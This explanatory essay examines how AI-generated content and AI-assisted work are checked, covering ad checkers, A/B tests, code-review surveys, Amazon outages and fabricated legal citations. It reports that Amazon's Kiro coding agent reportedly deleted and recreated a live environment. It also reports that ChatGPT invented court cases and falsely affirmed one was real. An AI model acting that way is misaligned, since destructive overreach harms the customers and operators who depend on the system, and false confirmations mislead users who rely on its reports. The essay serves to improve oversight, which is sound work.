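In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025), Amazon had people accept or reject 150,000 AI-written texts for its search advertisements, then compared their decisions with those of an automated checker. The checker used rules to catch problems such as banned mentions of a sale, and an LLM judge to assess relevance.

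| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 88.31% | 8.90% | 97.21% |
| People reject | 1.53% | 1.26% | 2.79% |

The checker agreed with people on 89.57% of ads, which the paper presents as substantial, but accepting every ad would have produced 97.21% agreement. The checker caught 45% of the ads that people rejected, and people had rejected only 12% of the ads it rejected. Stricter thresholds raised the share caught to 65% but also rejected more than a third of the ads that people had accepted. Amazon could tolerate many unnecessary rejections because writing another ad costs very little and the checker was 200 times cheaper than human review.

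The human decisions were not reliable either. When the researchers re-examined a sample, 29% of the rejections and 3% of the acceptances were mistakes. Because reviewers accepted nearly all the ads, the wrongly accepted ones made up about 2.9% of the total. Reviewers correctly rejected about 2.0%, so they missed roughly three in five of the bad ads. Liu and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake into an error rate of 3.71% and call the human evaluations trustworthy.

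The live tests show that commercial metrics can be a poor measure of accuracy. In the first test, on 3,000 search terms, the AI-written ads had a higher click-through rate than the standard ones, by 1.21 percentage points on mobile and 0.38 on desktop, though neither result was statistically significant. But about 10% of the ads did not match the products on the page they led to, a problem that could not be seen from clicks alone. For "Stanley Cup", the AI system could write about ice hockey when shoppers wanted a fashionable water bottle. The team reduced the mismatches to 1% by changing how the system looked up products.

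In the second test, on 10,000 search terms, clicks rose by 8% on mobile and 9% on desktop. The abstract describes this as up to 9% higher click-through rates, but in the results table the 9% is the increase in clicks. The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared, did not change significantly. Most of the gain seems to have come from the search engine showing the ads more often, which is valuable to Amazon but not evidence that shoppers found them more accurate or appealing.

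### False statements that sell

A test can also succeed because of a false statement. Suppose a shop shows a new description of a jacket to 100,000 shoppers and the old one to another 100,000. The new description calls the jacket waterproof, although it keeps out only light rain. Purchases rise from 5,000 to 5,400, well beyond what chance would explain. Some buyers get wet and send the jacket back, so the return rate rises from 10% to 14%. Customers still keep 4,644 jackets, compared with 4,500 under the honest description.

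Tracking returns would expose this case, provided the shop waits until customers have had time to use the jacket in the rain. Returns rose from 500 to 756, and an increase that large would be extremely unlikely by chance. But a typical test covers many products at once. If only one description in 100 contains such a claim, the average return rate rises from 10% to about 10.04%. The shop would then need nearly nine million orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

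Some errors are rarer and more serious. Amazon's personalised titles can move "gluten-free" to a prominent place when a customer searches for it. If a similar system wrongly added the phrase to one cereal in 10,000, sales of that cereal would probably rise. An A/B test would count a purchase by a customer with coeliac disease as a success, and if the cereal made her ill, she might blame something else she ate and never complain.

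Researchers sometimes treat sales as the final test of quality. *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) measures false statements by comparing a listing with the model's own predictions about the product, and acknowledges that both could be wrong in the same way. It proposes that people check the listings against the product images, but calls a live test of clicks and purchases the most decisive validation. The human check is clearly the better test of factual accuracy. *CARTS* (2025) similarly reports that AI-written headings for groups of products raised clicks by 0.8% and additions to the shopping cart by 6.28%. These are good measures of whether the headings helped the shop, but a misleading heading could raise both.

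A company can guard against this by checking accuracy before it looks at sales. People would compare a random sample of descriptions from each version with the products themselves, and the company would reject a version that made more false statements, however well it sold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, they would have to check about 2,300 descriptions from each version. At three minutes per description, the checking would take about 230 hours, which is practical for a change that will affect millions of listings but not for every small edit.

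## Surveys of practitioners and published failures

Few organisations publish error rates for the checkers they use. Most of what outsiders know about everyday checking comes from the people who do it and from failures serious enough to reach the news.

Rao and colleagues at NIST heard from about 200 outside experts and from staff of more than ten US federal agencies. They list scaling human monitoring as a barrier, and how to balance automated monitoring with human-validated monitoring as an open question. One participant asked how human labelling should work alongside a model acting as a judge, but Rao and colleagues do not answer this. Others said that keeping people involved raises costs and that qualified staff are hard to hire.

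NIST staff took notes at the workshops rather than recording them, and two reviewers sorted the comments into themes. Problems in how people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the difference could also reflect who accepted the invitation. The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails.

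### A survey of 2,590 developers

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveys practitioners' opinions on one kind of checking, code review. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. In July and August 2026 they emailed 28,130 people there who had recently commented in code review, and used 2,590 responses, about 9% of those emailed.

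About 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI started helping to write code, and 22% said it had become easier. The table shows whether respondents now meet particular problems more or less often than before. The rest reported no change.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request is too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
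| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Evidence of adequate testing is missing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacks needed context | 20% | 47% |

The row on subtly incorrect code covers only errors that reviewers noticed, so the increase may mean that there are more such errors or that reviewers look harder.

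Most respondents liked using AI for review. For their own reviews, 78% said AI had improved quality and 4% said it had made it worse, while 68% said they were faster and 11% slower. Yet 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. These answers are compatible, since an AI reviewer can help a person find more defects and still miss many. But nobody tested the respondents on code with known defects, and in some of the experiments on assisted reviewers, people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

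The researchers also tested whether people who used AI review, or saw more of its comments, had less difficulty keeping up. None of their four measures was correlated with less difficulty, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (r = 0.16).

This doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to adopt it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. Suppose a company has 500 developers with a heavy review load and 500 with a light one. Without AI review, 80% of the first group and 30% of the second would struggle to keep up, and using it lowers each figure by ten percentage points. If 90% of the heavily loaded developers and 50% of the others use it, then 52% of users struggle, compared with 38% of non-users. The tool helps both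 groups, but its users are still more likely to struggle because more of them have heavy review loads.

Two other things make a benefit hard to detect in this survey. About 82% of respondents had used AI for review and 93% had seen comments from a review bot, so there was almost no unexposed group to compare them with. If AI makes reviewing faster, managers may also expect more reviews, which would leave people as busy as before. A company could learn more by giving an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with the teams still waiting.

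The result counts against the stronger claim that AI review solves the volume problem. Nearly everyone at this company had access to AI review, and respondents who found it difficult to keep up still outnumbered those who didn't by 3.4 to one.

Asked which practices had helped most, apart from using AI to review, respondents most often chose expecting authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to. Of those who answered, 27% put it in their top two. The researchers caution that respondents' reports of what helped don't show that the practices were effective. If authors "self-review" by asking the agent that wrote the code to check it, the check may well share the agent's blind spots.

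### Who writes about code review online

The interview and survey results sometimes differed. Interviewees complained that authors repeated the same mistakes and ignored comments, but survey respondents said both problems had become less common. The researchers had chosen most of the interviewees because they reviewed more code than almost anyone else, but drew the survey sample at random. Asking only the busiest reviewers would have made some problems look more widespread than they were.

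Public writing has a similar selection problem on a larger scale. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and had language models label the arguments in a random sample of 3,100. They chose this approach after their own measurements of GitHub gave conflicting results depending on whether the developer who started an agent counted as an independent reviewer. They used the labels to build a theory with 67 proposed relationships, such as links between the volume of code and the depth of review. Its main claim is that AI can make software better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

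Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters, vendors promoting their products, and people looking back after something went wrong. They rely on the breadth of their sources to reduce the problem, but breadth helps only if the sources have different biases. Suppose 70% of 10,000 developers are happy with AI review. If 1% of the happy ones and 5% of the unhappy ones write about it, about 68% of the posts will be negative, and collecting ten times as many posts won't change that. Vendors' posts are biased in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear whether the whole collection is too positive or too negative.

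Counting opinions in this collection would also be a mistake because the balance between them partly reflects the method. The researchers deliberately searched for opposing views and instructed one labelling model to look for harms and another to look for benefits, which is sensible for finding arguments but not for measuring how common each view is. Language models decided which documents were relevant. The reported test of those decisions was agreement with a stronger model (a kappa of 0.75), which can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

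The theory is therefore a list of hypotheses, and the researchers present it that way. Its value is in suggesting what to measure.

### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

A company's public explanation of a failure can show which check was in place and why it missed the error. Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

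Amazon and the press disagree about AI's role in the incidents. The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents dating back to the third quarter of the previous year, and that this reference was gone before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It also said the newspaper had corrected some of its original claims.

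These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The document covers several months, while Amazon's reply covers about a week. The categories also differ, because an engineer who makes a change by hand on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. The deletion is weak evidence either way, since someone could have removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

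In the incident that Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the tool supplied the advice. The engineer may also have been at fault for trusting it, and the wiki's owners for not updating the wiki.

Amazon does not say whether any person or software checked the advice before the engineer acted on it. A common automated check compares an AI system's answer with the document it came from. If the answer matched the wiki, that check would have passed it, just as the judge in the refund example accepted a delivery date that appeared in the customer's message. Catching such an error requires comparing the advice with the live system, or at least flagging answers that depend on pages nobody has updated in a long time.

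Amazon does identify a failure in another safeguard, saying its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Software companies often limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it to a small group first. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and releases a change to 1% of its customers. Those customers should place about eight orders in five minutes. The odds of them placing none by chance are about one in 4,000, so if no orders arrive, software can reverse the change automatically. The shop loses about eight orders instead of the 60,000 it would lose in a six-hour outage. Amazon has not explained which limit failed, so it is unclear whether a staged release would have helped.

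The reports also conflict over what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they do not need this approval. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which cites internal documents reported by several outlets, instead describes temporarily stricter rules for changes to roughly 335 critical retail systems.

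Senior approval might not have prevented the wiki incident, because a senior engineer who saw only the proposed change, or who consulted the same wiki, could easily have approved it. Approval would help most if the reviewer had to confirm the facts behind the change from another source.

### A coding agent with too much access

A smaller incident a few months earlier, in mid-December 2025, involved a different kind of check. A tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track spending stopped working in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls.

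Access controls are deterministic checks of whether an account has permission to delete something, not whether deleting it is a good idea. If someone grants too much permission, the check can work as designed and still let a disastrous action through every time. That appears to be what happened here, if Amazon's explanation is right.

A company spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, which should have provided another check. The public accounts do not establish whether Kiro asked and somebody approved, or whether engineers had changed the setting. The difference matters for prevention because a person who saw the request could have refused it, but may have approved it out of habit, whereas a changed setting would have left nobody the chance to refuse.

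Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it had not been before. The company argues that misconfigured access can cause trouble with any developer tool, with or without AI. This is true, but an agent that chooses its own actions makes broad permissions riskier, because it may do something the engineer who granted them never considered. The remedy is much the same whichever account of AI's role is right: narrower permissions, and a second person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.

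### Citations that do not exist, and citations that do not support the claim

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up and stood by them when questioned. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. The other had signed the filing without reading the cases.

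Neither ChatGPT's second answer nor the signature supplied any new evidence, though both looked like checks. The second answer came from the same model as the first, and the signature was a formality. Looking up the citations in a legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes.

A law firm could automate that lookup almost completely. Software extracts each citation, searches a database for the volume and page, and compares the name, court and date with those in the filing. The name comparison is needed because an invented citation may point to a page from a real but unrelated case. The lookup will sometimes raise false alarms, such as when a citation contains a typing error or the database lacks an unpublished decision, so the software also needs an "unable to verify" verdict. A similar search can confirm that a quotation appears in the decision.

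It is much harder to check whether the decision supports the lawyer's claim. Suppose a brief says a court ruled that shops must honour a refund date given by mistake. The cited decision exists and contains the quoted sentence, but the sentence comes from a judge who disagreed with the ruling. Or suppose the court did rule that way, but only because the shop had repeated the wrong date after the customer asked about it. To catch either error, a checker has to read the decision, work out which parts carry legal force, and compare the facts of the two cases. An LLM judge with the full text may help, but LLM judges have done poorly at finding planted errors in long documents, so a lawyer still has to read the decisions that the argument depends on.

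A firm's procedure can therefore run correctly and still miss the harder errors. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, of which two are invented and four are real but do not support the argument. The lookup catches the two invented ones and passes the other 38. A report that "38 of 40 citations exist" would be accurate, but a partner in a hurry might take it to mean that 38 are sound, when only 34 are.

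Before relying on the procedure, the firm can test for this by taking old briefs whose citations lawyers have confirmed, swapping some of the citations between arguments, and running the checks. Every citation would still exist, so the lookup should pass them all, and only a check of what the decisions support could catch the swaps. Careless swaps will be easier to spot than real mistakes, so the firm should swap decisions on closely related points.

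### Why incidents do not give an error rate

An error becomes a published incident only if it gets past the checks and somebody notices it, traces it to its cause, and makes it public. The public record therefore omits the errors that checkers caught and those that nobody noticed. Suppose five of one company's ten serious failures in a year become public, but only two of another company's 40 do. The second company has fewer public failures, although it has four times as many in total.

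Some errors are also much more likely to become public than others. Millions of people notice when a large shop's checkout stops working. In court, the opposing side has the motive and the means to look up every citation, and a case that doesn't exist makes a better news story than one that a lawyer has misread. News reports may therefore make invented cases look more common, relative to misread ones, than they are.

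Participants in NIST's workshops raised similar concerns. Rao and colleagues quote one who said incidents are "so dependent on news coverage", and others who said companies have little incentive to report them and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Incident databases can't fully correct for this, partly because each has its own criteria for what to include.

Amazon's outages also show why a count of failures means little unless we know how much work produced them. If there were four incidents in the week and AI tools played a part in one, that quarter would be lower than expected if engineers had used AI for half of their changes, but higher if they had used it for a tenth. Amazon's statement does not say what share of changes involved AI, and four incidents would be too few for a firm conclusion even if it did.

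A single incident can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen, and it can show other companies an error to test for. A company worried about outdated documents could collect 200 wiki pages it knows are wrong, have its AI tool give advice based on each one, and count how many of the answers its checker flags. If the checker flagged 120, its detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. News reports cannot provide such a rate, though it would apply only to that checker and that kind of error.
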